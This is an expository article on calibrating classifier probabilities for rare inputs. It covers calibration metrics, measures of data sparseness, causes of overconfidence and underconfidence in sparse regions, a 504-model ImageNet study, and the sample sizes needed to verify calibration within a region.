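# Calibration of predicted probabilities on rare inputs

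## Calibration, rare inputs and how sparseness is measured

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives agree with how often the predicted events happen. scikit-learn's user guide *Probability calibration* gives the usual example: of the cases to which a calibrated classifier gives a value near 0.8, about 80% turn out positive. People act on such probabilities when they use medical risk scores, weather forecasts and fraud filters. Calibration is hardest to achieve and to check for kinds of input that were rare in the data, because the model had few examples to learn from and there are few outcomes to compare its probabilities with.

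### Calibration and the conditional probability

A predicted probability comes from a function $f$ that takes a description of a case, $x$ (a patient's age and test results, say, or the pixels of a photograph), and returns a number between 0 and 1. The outcome $Y$ is then 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Nobody observes the probability itself, so one outcome cannot show that a forecast of 0.8 was wrong. Calibration gets round this by grouping cases. With $X$ standing for an input drawn at random from the population, $f$ is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it gives,

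$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p) = p.$$

The calibration condition groups cases only by their predicted probability. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that you can learn from calibration how many events will occur, but not which ones.

A much stronger demand is that the forecast be right for each input separately:

$$f(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

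A model is calibrated if its predictions always equal the conditional probability, which is the true probability of the outcome given the exact input. Many calibrated models don't meet this condition. The simplest predicts the overall frequency of the outcome for every input, which makes it useless for telling inputs apart.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a condition and 50 have a rare form. If the risk of a complication is 10% with the common form and 50% with the rare one, about 120 patients (95 + 25), or 12%, will have the complication. A model that predicts 12% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, because 12% of the patients given that prediction have the complication. But it doesn't distinguish between patients, and its prediction for those with the rare form is 38 percentage points too low. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification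 [Lecture Notes]* uses the same contrast between the overall average and the true conditional probability to separate calibration from accuracy.

One reason to settle for calibration, the weaker condition, is that the data contain only outcomes, so the conditional probability can't be observed. Another is that calibration is useful to a person who has only the forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. With the true probabilities, the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is merely calibrated, this is still the best rule that uses the forecast alone. That guarantee doesn't cover a doctor who can see that a patient has the rare form, because the doctor has information that the 12% forecast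 leaves out.

### Scoring the forecasts

The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid f(X)) - f(X)\,\big|.$$

Its use is to put a single figure on how far a model's probabilities are off, with each prediction counting in proportion to how many cases receive it. In practice a model may never give exactly the same number twice, so analysts sort the $n$ predictions into $K$ bins and compute

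$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,\bar{y}_k - \bar{f}_k\,\big|,$$

where bin $k$ holds $n_k$ cases with observed frequency $\bar{y}_k$ and mean prediction $\bar{f}_k$.

A low binned ECE is weak evidence of a low ECE, because binning can drastically change the measured error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example in which $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the event happens exactly when $X$ falls in the middle half. Always predicting 1/2 is calibrated, so the ECE is 0. If the prediction changes very slightly, to $(1-\epsilon)/2 + \epsilon x$, every input gets a different prediction and the outcome is certain given the prediction, so the ECE jumps to 1/2. With two bins, the measured error is only $\epsilon/4$.

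Two other scores compare each forecast directly with its outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

and it is useful for comparing models on the same cases, because in expectation nothing beats the conditional probability. Log loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,y_i \log f(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-f(x_i))\,\big],$$

and it suits training, and settings where confident mistakes are costly, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what actually happened approaches zero.

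Neither of them measures calibration alone. scikit-learn warns that a lower Brier score can belong to a worse calibrated model that is better at telling cases apart. Writing $p^*(x)$ for the conditional probability, Gopalan and Hu split the expected score into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-p^*(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p^*(X))^2\big].$$

The last term is randomness that no model using these inputs can remove. Nobody knows how large it is in real data, but we can calculate it in the invented example.

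| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Error on the rare form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% for everyone | 0 | 0.1056 | 0.367 | 38 points too low |
| 10% for everyone | 0.02 | 0.1060 | 0.369 | 40 points too low |
| 10% for the common form, 50% for the rare | 0 | 0.0980 | 0.343 | none |

The irreducible part of the Brier score is 0.0980, and giving everyone 12% adds only 0.0076, even though the prediction is off by 38 points for one patient in twenty. ECE does not distinguish this useless model from the perfect one. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) attributes this to the standard analysis, which treats all inputs with similar confidence as exchangeable, wherever they lie in the input space. Metrics that compute the calibration gap region by region avoid this problem but need more data.

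### Correcting a trained model

Few models are calibrated after training, and practitioners usually correct them by recalibration, which doesn't require retraining. They fit a function $h$ on a calibration set of labelled cases kept out of training, and $h$ maps each predicted probability $f(x)$ to a corrected one, $h(f(x))$. The simplest version sorts predictions into bins and replaces each one with the outcome frequency observed in its bin.

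The correction has to be fitted on cases that are new to the model, because a model does better on its training data than on new data. According to scikit-learn, a correction fitted on the training data pushes probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should.

The function $h$ takes only the score as input. Suppose a hospital has the model that gives every patient 10%, and recalibrating it on a large, representative calibration set changes 10% to 12%. The result is perfectly calibrated, but patients with the rare form still get a probability 38 percentage points too low.

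### Three ways to measure support

A region is a set of inputs defined by their features, such as photographs taken at night or women over 80 with diabetes. The set of all inputs that received a prediction of 0.8 is not a region, since its members may have nothing else in common. A low-support region has few training or calibration cases, and the inputs in it are rare inputs. A model has little basis for its predictions in a region without training cases, and nobody can check how good its predictions are without calibration cases from that region. One shortage can occur without the other, as when a hospital's calibration set lacks a group of patients who were common in the training data.

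When features are categorical, one can measure sparseness by counting records. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, define the coverage of a combination of values as the number of records that match it, whatever their other attributes. They consider coverage too low if it falls below a threshold, and mention a rule of thumb of around 30 and survey advice of 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. In their example of widowed Hispanic women in a set of criminal records, low coverage might lead a tool to predict that all of them will reoffend.

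Counting the records in each cell is transparent, but it works only for a small number of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each make 1,048,576 cells, so a data set of a million records has on average less than one record per cell. Some empty cells are harmless because the combination hardly ever occurs (teenagers with graduate degrees, for example). Asudeh and colleagues want a human expert to rule out such combinations and to choose which attributes to include.

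Images and text have no obvious cells, so researchers measure distance instead. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, define the proximity of an input $x$ as

$$D(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{N}_K(x)} \mathrm{dist}(x, x_i)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_K(x)$ is the set of its $K$ nearest neighbours. They set $K$ to 10 and look for neighbours in held-out data. They measure distance between the numbers in the network's penultimate layer, the internal description of an input from which the network computes its answer. An average distance of 0.5 gives a proximity of 0.61, and an average distance of 3 gives 0.05. Low proximity means a sparse area.

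A proximity score has no absolute meaning, because doubling every number in the layer it is computed from lowers every score without changing the ranking. To test for bias, Xiong and colleagues rank the cases by proximity, split them into five equal groups and compare the top group with the bottom one. This method always produces a bottom fifth, even when the data has no areas sparse enough to matter.

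The remaining approach estimates a probability density, roughly how thickly the data lie around a point. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, call an input atypical if it is improbable under every class:

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(X=x \mid Y=y).$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate these densities by fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class, again in the penultimate layer. Language models require no extra fitting because they already assign a probability to any prompt. In a news-sorting task, a prompt about Delta Air Lines preparing for bankruptcy was among the most typical 1%, while their example of an atypical prompt is a story about tennis fans and a Houston man nicknamed "Mattress Mack". They point out that density is closely related to neighbour distance, since density is low where the nearest neighbour is far away.

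### How the description changes the answer

Density depends on the units and coordinates in which someone chose to record the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the argument with the textbook formula for a change of variables. If $z = g(x)$ is an invertible re-description of a one-dimensional input, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

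Density rises where $g$ squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them out. If waiting times have density $e^{-x}$, the density at a wait of 5 is 134 times lower than at 0.1, so a wait of 5 looks rare. If we record $z = e^{-x}$ instead, which carries the same information, the density is 1 everywhere and no wait looks rarer than another. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) applies the same function to another distribution, and some low-density values get high density. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable $g$ can produce any ranking of points by density, even when the density estimate is perfect.

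The share of cases inside a fixed region does not change under such a re-description, as long as the region's boundaries move with it. A count therefore depends less on the description than a density does, but it still depends on where someone draws the boundaries. No patient is rare if sex is the only variable, but with enough detail every patient is unique. Höltgen finds the same choice in the probability itself. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors might have used other categories.

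Neural networks add a further difficulty because their internal features discard information about the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is chance. Proximity computed from features like these could rate a dog as a well-supported input.

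Even a good measure of sparseness leaves out location. Two regions of data can be equally sparse but far apart, and the model's errors in them need not be similar. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish the density around a point from its position.

### Rare inputs, rare outcomes and inputs from elsewhere

A rare outcome is an event with a low probability, and it can happen among ordinary inputs. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a million ordinary payments contain about 1,000 frauds, enough to check whether a forecast of 0.1% is right. A rare input can also have a likely outcome. Few women carry Jolie's mutation, but by that estimate most carriers will develop the disease. Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish rare classes from rare inputs by measuring class rarity separately as $-\log P(Y=y)$,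 which does not involve the input.

Xiong and colleagues use a looser grouping, listing rare diseases, minority populations and samples with distribution shift together as examples of low proximity. But a rare disease need not produce unusual inputs, because its early cases may look like other patients.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates how this differs from a rare input, using a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A European sign that appears in only a few training images is a rare input, while a Chinese sign is outside the conditions the system was designed for. Usage varies here too, and Hodge and colleagues use a broad definition under which both signs count as out-of-distribution for the model.

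The narrower usage is more helpful for calibration, because more data from the same source will eventually fill in a rare region, but no number of European road images will supply the Chinese sign. In the extreme case, a model that can only output "cat" or "dog" has no correct probability to give for an airplane. An input's distance from the training data does not show whether more data from the same source would help, because, as Li and colleagues note, an outlier may come from a thin part of the training distribution.

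The boundary between rare and common inputs can also move after training. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the conditional probabilities stay the same, as when a vision system trained on daytime images is used at night. Suppose both models for the 1,000 patients are used at a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare form. The complication rate there is 30%, so the model that gives everyone 12%, which was perfectly calibrated on the original patients, is 18 percentage points too low on average, while the model that gives 10% for the common form and 50% for the rare form remains calibrated.

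## How models come to misstate probabilities on rare inputs

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of its predicted labels that are right, and underconfident if its confidence is lower. Both errors occur on rare inputs, for several reasons.

### A small share of the training loss

Training usually means adjusting a model's parameters until the average log loss over the training cases is as low as possible. If a region holds a share $w$ of the cases, that average is

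$$L = w\,L_{\text{region}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{rest}},$$

so an error inside the region counts only in proportion to $w$. Among the 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the rare form, replacing the blanket forecast of 12% with the correct probabilities lowers the average log loss by 0.023. If only 5 patients in 10,000 had the rare form, getting their forecast right would lower it by about 0.0003.

A low weight does no harm by itself. If the model can give the rare form its own probability and has plenty of data, correct forecasts for both groups still produce the lowest average loss, however small $w$ is. The weight matters when the model can't fit both groups accurately. For example, a model that can't distinguish the two forms predicts 12% for both, close to the common form's 10% risk. If half the training cases had the rare form, it would predict 30%.

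Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this for well-specified models, meaning models in which some setting of the parameters gives the true conditional probabilities. For such a model, no method beats plain minimisation of the average log loss by more than a constant factor, even if the mix of inputs later changes. This guarantee does not hold for a misspecified model, where it can be better to give more weight to training cases that resemble the new mix.

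### Memorising isolated cases

A flexible model has enough parameters to fit an isolated case separately, so its forecast for a rare region rests on a handful of outcomes. Suppose the true risk in a region is 50% and the training data contain three cases from it. The best-fitting forecast is the observed frequency in those three cases. There is a one in four chance that all three had the same outcome, which would make the forecast 0% or 100%. With a single case, the best-fitting forecast is always 0% or 100%.

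Log loss encourages extreme forecasts because the penalty on a training case keeps falling as the predicted probability of its observed outcome approaches 1. A model that already labels every training case correctly can therefore still lower its loss by enlarging its parameters. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a logistic regression that has more parameters than training cases and can separate the two outcomes perfectly. No parameter values minimize the loss, so the parameters grow without limit during training and the forecasts end up close to 0 or 1.

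*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines memorisation more exactly. A learning algorithm memorises a training example's label if the trained model predicts that label for the example, but a model trained without the example probably would not. The paper argues that an algorithm may have to memorise to get close to the lowest possible error, because many data sets have a "long tail" of rare and atypical examples. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), useful examples from the tail can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled cases, so the algorithm has to memorise the useless ones too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that this may make the model worse if many labels are wrong.

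That argument is about accuracy, and calibration can suffer even when accuracy improves. Suppose 70% of patients of a rare kind respond to a drug, and the training data contain one such patient. A model that predicts the same outcome for the next such patient will be right 58% of the time on average ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), which is better than a coin toss. But if its confidence in that prediction is near 100%, it is overconfident by about 42 percentage points.

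*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why overfitting is worse for a rare class in linear classifiers with about as many features as training cases. On new data, each class's scores follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. On the training data, fitting raises every score that would fall below a cut-off to the cut-off, so the classifier appears to make no mistakes. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and 15% of cases in the minority class, more than half of the minority scores were raised this way. Fitting can distort the scores only by a limited total amount, and the minority class uses little of it because it has few cases. Even with the decision boundary adjusted for the imbalance, calibration got worse as the minority shrank. The theorem covers rare classes, not rare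 inputs, but a small cluster of unusual inputs would plausibly be just as easy to overfit.

### Extrapolating from dense regions

Where a model has no training cases, its forecast depends entirely on the function it fitted elsewhere, but may still be right. Suppose a logistic regression fitted to patients aged 40 to 60 predicts the risk of a disease from age. The fitted log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are $-6 + 0.08 \times \text{age}$, which gives a risk of 12% at age 50 and 60% at age 80. If the true log-odds follow that line, the forecast for 80-year-olds is calibrated even though the data include nobody over 60. If the risk instead stops rising at 60, the true figure for 80-year-olds is 23%, and no amount of data on younger patients would reveal the error.

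Small errors also grow with distance. If the line is right at age 50 but its slope is off by 0.01, the forecast at age 80 becomes 52% or 67%. In the theorem of Ge and colleagues, the extra log loss on the new mix of inputs is, up to a logarithmic factor, at most of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information about the parameters a case carries in the training mix and in the new mix. New inputs need not have been common in training. But the bound becomes large if their forecasts depend on parameters that the training cases barely pin down.

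Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are close to well specified because they are so expressive. This gives little assurance that the models' probabilities are accurate on rare inputs, because the main theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. A large network can usually fit the same training cases in many ways that give different predictions on other inputs.

Bai and colleagues prove that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident at every forecast above 50%, even when the model is correctly specified. With $d$ features and $n$ cases, the bias is small and roughly proportional to $d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. This result averages over all inputs that receive a given forecast, so it doesn't separate rare inputs from common ones.

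Neural networks can extrapolate much more dramatically. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from the function $\max(0,t)$, known as ReLU. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, and within each piece its class scores are linear functions of the input. Anyone who moves outwards from the origin in a straight line, through the points $\alpha x$ for growing $\alpha$, eventually enters a piece and never leaves it. From there on, the gap between the scores of two classes has the form $c\alpha + b$. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes gives the leading class a confidence of

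$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c\alpha+b)}}, \qquad c>0.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$, and it approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows. Hein and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any number of classes and almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same linear part in any piece. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

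Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem on trained networks, multiplying images of random noise by a growing constant until confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on photographs. Most of the multiplied inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have a maximum, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to bounded inputs. But even when they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the noise images received a confidence above 95%.

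Other designs avoid high confidence on inputs far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training case has less influence on more distant inputs, so an input far from all of them gets nearly equal probabilities for every class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a neural network, which provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence on such inputs.

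The ReLU theorem describes inputs enormously far from the training data, but most rare inputs lie in gaps in the data or near its edges. There, networks often become less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on shifted versions of eight image and text data sets, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. For networks trained to classify, that constant was close to the class frequencies in the training data, which is the best forecast a network can make without using the input.

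Kang and colleagues attribute this to training, which adapts each layer's weights to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants built into the network dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. Their findings are compatible with the ReLU theorem because Hein and colleagues made inputs larger without limit, while Kang and colleagues used inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar content.

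Returning to the training average can make a model underconfident, as when a network still recognises most of the sketches but spreads its probability over all the classes. But the average gives low confidence only when the classes are balanced. In a screening data set where 2% of people have skin cancer, a model that falls back on the average gives a 98% probability of no cancer. Xiong and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of overconfidence in which a model is also 98% confident that a dark-skinned patient has no cancer, although the patient's risk is 40%.

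### Regularisation and underconfidence

Developers limit memorisation by regularisation, which often means adding a penalty for large parameters to the training loss. The penalty doesn't depend on how many cases a parameter affects, so it has the most influence on parameters that affect few cases. Suppose a logistic regression predicts a 10% chance of a complication for patients with the common form of a disease, and adds a coefficient $\beta$ to the log-odds for patients with the rare form. Training minimises the average log loss plus $0.001\beta^2$. If 5% of patients have the rare form, and half of those have the complication, the model's forecast for the rare form is 42%. If only 0.5% have the rare form, and half of those still have the complication, the same penalty lowers the forecast to 19%.

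The penalty always pulls forecasts towards the majority, but whether this makes them overconfident or underconfident depends on the region. A 19% forecast for patients with the rare form means 81% confidence in "no complication", which is far too high when half of them have one. But if 5% of all patients had the rare form and their true risk were 99%, the same penalty would give them a forecast of 84%, which is underconfident by 15 percentage points.

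*Think before you shrink* (2023) found that applying the same penalty to all coefficients squeezed predictions together in samples of 50 cases from real data. The effect of body mass index, a strong predictor, shrank too far because the same penalty applied to the weaker predictors. Calibration was better when the amount of shrinkage could vary between predictors. Body mass index is not a rare feature, but the result illustrates why one penalty rarely suits every coefficient.

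Regularisation often helps overall, and Bai and colleagues expect it to reduce the calibration error of logistic regression in general. They add that the regularisation strength that is best for accuracy may not be best for calibration. By the same reasoning, a strength that suits regions with plenty of data can be too high for a rare one.

### The 504-model study

These mechanisms can have opposite effects, so only measurement can show which is stronger. In the largest test, Xiong and colleagues (2023) examined 504 image classifiers from timm, a public library of trained models. All were built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

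Confidence is usually lower in sparse areas, so comparing all images from sparse areas with all those from dense areas would mix the effect of proximity with that of confidence. Xiong and colleagues therefore matched images by confidence. For each model, they drew 10,000 images at random from the top fifth by proximity and paired each with an image from the bottom fifth that had received similar confidence. Then they did the reverse, starting with 10,000 low-proximity images. They discarded any pair whose confidences differed by more than 0.05 and merged the rest into a high-proximity set $B_H$ and a low-proximity set $B_L$ with about the same average confidence.

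The bias index is the difference in accuracy between these two sets:

$$\text{Bias index} = \mathrm{Acc}(B_H) - \mathrm{Acc}(B_L).$$

A difference of 0.05 means that predictions made with the same confidence were right 5 percentage points more often in dense areas. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for more than 80% of the models. With 504 tests, about 25 would be significant by chance even if no model were biased, so Xiong and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test. The difference was still significant for 72% of the models after the correction.

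More accurate models tended to have a larger bias index. Among the accurate ones, transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, had more bias than convolutional networks, which build up from small patches. Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides all of a model's scores by one number, did not noticeably change the bias. Xiong and colleagues proposed a correction that uses proximity.

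The models became less confident in sparse areas, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy did. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, in general, if confidence only partly adjusts to a drop in accuracy, overconfidence must grow as the task gets harder.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that overfitting may produce the overconfidence. At low proximity, accuracy in their study was 31.67 percentage points higher on the training images than on the validation images, which the models had not seen in training. At high proximity, the gap was 0.6 points. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because low-proximity images may simply be hard to recognise.

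Proximity depends on a model's internal features, so an image can count as sparse when the model represents it badly, even if similar photographs are common. With up to 20,000 images in each set, a difference of about one percentage point can be statistically significant, so a significant bias may still be small. The results from the 504 models are also not independent, since many of the models have closely related designs and all were tested on the same collection of photographs.

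The study's most important limit is that it pools all sparse regions together. Its lowest fifth may contain unusual dog breeds, odd camera angles and badly lit kitchens, and the bias index is only an average across them. A model could be badly overconfident about the kitchens and underconfident about the dogs. The result is a reason to suspect overconfidence in a sparse region, but it isn't enough to work out how far to correct the forecasts there.

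The bias isn't inevitable either. After the Bonferroni correction, 28% of the models, about 140, showed no significant bias. They may still have had some, but the less accurate models, mostly convolutional networks, tended to have a lower bias index.

### Tests on newer models

Later work often repeats the 2023 finding without retesting it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports it as a general tendency, and Barbera and colleagues cite it as a reason to develop new methods. Newer experiments have mostly concerned dataset shift. One, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), involved training 420 models.

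*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three image classifiers it calls current-generation (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038.

They then tested the models on 97 versions of ImageNet, either newly collected or altered by effects such as fog, blur and pixelation. The older models became more overconfident, as earlier studies had found. On a newly collected set of photographs, their ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both generations, but the newer models had started out underconfident, so the rise partly cancelled their original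 error.

Hekler and colleagues tested shift rather than proximity. A foggy photograph may or may not lie in a sparse area, and they did not calculate a bias index, so their results don't show whether the newer models have less of the bias found in 2023. The generations of models also overlap, since Xiong and colleagues had already examined BEiT.

The improvement did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the models on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and then degraded the test images. Calibration error rose with classification error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. If so, many of the altered ImageNet photographs may not have been rare inputs for the newer models.

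## How many labelled cases a region needs

To measure a model's calibration error in one region, a developer has to compare its predicted probabilities with the outcomes there. The precision of this measurement depends on how many labelled cases the region contains.

### Fourteen right out of twenty

Suppose a developer has a calibration set of 10,000 random cases. A region that holds 0.2% of all inputs will contain about 20 of them, though chance could easily make that 12 or 29. Say there are 20, and the model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.90 on each. If the model is well calibrated in that region, about 18 of the predictions should be right, but suppose only 14 are.

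Whether that shortfall means anything depends on how much such a count varies by luck. Score each case 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the probability that it is right. A single score has mean $p$ and variance

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent cases add up, so the number right among $n$ cases has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number by $n$ to get a frequency divides its variance by $n^2$, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation:

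$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, the standard error is about 6.7 percentage points. The observed frequency of 70% is 20 points below the forecast, or about three standard errors.

If frequencies followed a bell curve, a shortfall that large would happen about once in 700 tries. But a calibrated model would make only two mistakes here on average, and the distribution of such a small count is lopsided. The exact binomial calculation gives

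$$P(\text{14 or fewer right}) = \sum_{k=0}^{14}\binom{20}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{20-k} \approx 0.011,$$

or about once in 89 tries. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, describes the same problem in the standard chi-square tests of fit. They assume that every group has enough expected successes and failures for the bell curve to be a fair approximation, and they can raise too many or too few alarms when it isn't.

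The exact 95% interval for the true frequency contains every $p$ for which "14 or fewer" and "14 or more" each have a probability of at least 2.5%. It runs from 0.46 to 0.88, which excludes the forecast of 0.90. This is fair evidence of overconfidence, but the error could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percentage points. Changing the forecast to 0.70 would therefore be rash, and a developer would do better to pull the estimate towards a value based on more data (shrinkage).

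With only 20 labelled cases in a region, the check will also miss errors that matter. For a forecast of 0.90, 14 right out of 20 is the highest count that would indicate overconfidence at the 5% level. If the labels were really right 80% of the time, the count would be that low in only 20% of samples, so the check would usually miss an error of 10 points. It can't detect underconfidence at all, because even 20 right out of 20 has a 12% chance of happening when the forecast is correct. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 right out of 29.

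All of this assumes the cases are independent. If the 20 cases are photographs of five patients, and the model gets each patient's photographs all right or all wrong, the 20 photographs provide only as much information as five independent cases.

### The price of a precise estimate

To get a 95% margin of $m$ on either side, set $1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$ equal to $m$ and solve for the number of cases:

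$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

For a margin of 2 points at $p = 0.9$, this gives $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0004 \approx 864$ cases. These must all lie in the region, so a developer who labels inputs at random would need to label about $864 / 0.002 = 432{,}000$.

| Cases in the region | Standard error at 0.9 | Approximate 95% margin | Random cases to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 13 points | 10,000 |
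| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points | 50,000 |
| 864 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points | 432,000 |
| 3,457 | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 1.7 million |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Forecasts near 0.5 need the most cases for a given margin, because $p(1-p)$ is largest there. At 0.5, a 2-point margin takes 2,401 cases. The margin in the first row is rough, because the normal approximation is unreliable for 20 cases.

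A 2-point margin doesn't guarantee that the developer will notice a 2-point error. If the labels are right 88% of the time rather than 90%, a sample of 864 will show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 1,860 cases.

Real data sets can be just as uneven, even when they don't seem sparse. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses a Pew survey that asked 4,591 American adults what impact they expected AI to have, and divides them into 12 groups by race or ethnicity and education. A calibration set of 1,383 people contained 355 from the largest group and only 32 from the smallest. For a forecast of 0.9, the margin is about 3 points in the largest group and 10 points in the smallest.

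### Labelling the region on purpose

Most of those 432,000 labels would go to inputs outside the region. If the developer can pick out the region's inputs before labelling, 864 labels are enough.

A developer can select photographs taken at night before labelling them, because the time stamp identifies them. An archive may hold millions, and annotators can label any they receive. The developer still has to search about 432,000 unlabelled photographs to find 864 from a region with 0.2% of inputs, but that search takes little computing time.

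Seeking out more cases to label works less well for carriers of a rare mutation, because finding them may require a genetic test for everybody. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient survives for a decade, take years to observe regardless of budget. If only 300 people have a disease, a study that needs 864 labelled cases can't get them.

Evaluators can choose cases based on their inputs but not on their outcomes. A random sample of night photographs gives a fair estimate of accuracy at night. Night photographs that users complained about would exaggerate the error rate, and adjusting for the time of day would not correct this.

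For the region itself, a random selection needs no further adjustment. But the labelled set as a whole now contains too many cases from the region, so any estimate for all inputs, including a recalibration function, needs weights. Suppose the developer labels 864 cases from the region and 9,136 from elsewhere. The region then makes up 8.64% of the labelled cases but only 0.2% of inputs. Each case gets the weight

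$$w_i = \frac{\text{its group's share of all inputs}}{\text{its group's share of the labelled cases}},$$

which is 0.023 inside the region and 1.09 outside. The weighted frequency is

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the model is right 70% of the time in the region and 90% elsewhere, the unweighted overall accuracy is 88.3%, and weighting corrects it to 90.0%.

Weighting makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. A common formula for it is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. Here it is about 9,170, only 8% below the actual 10,000 cases.

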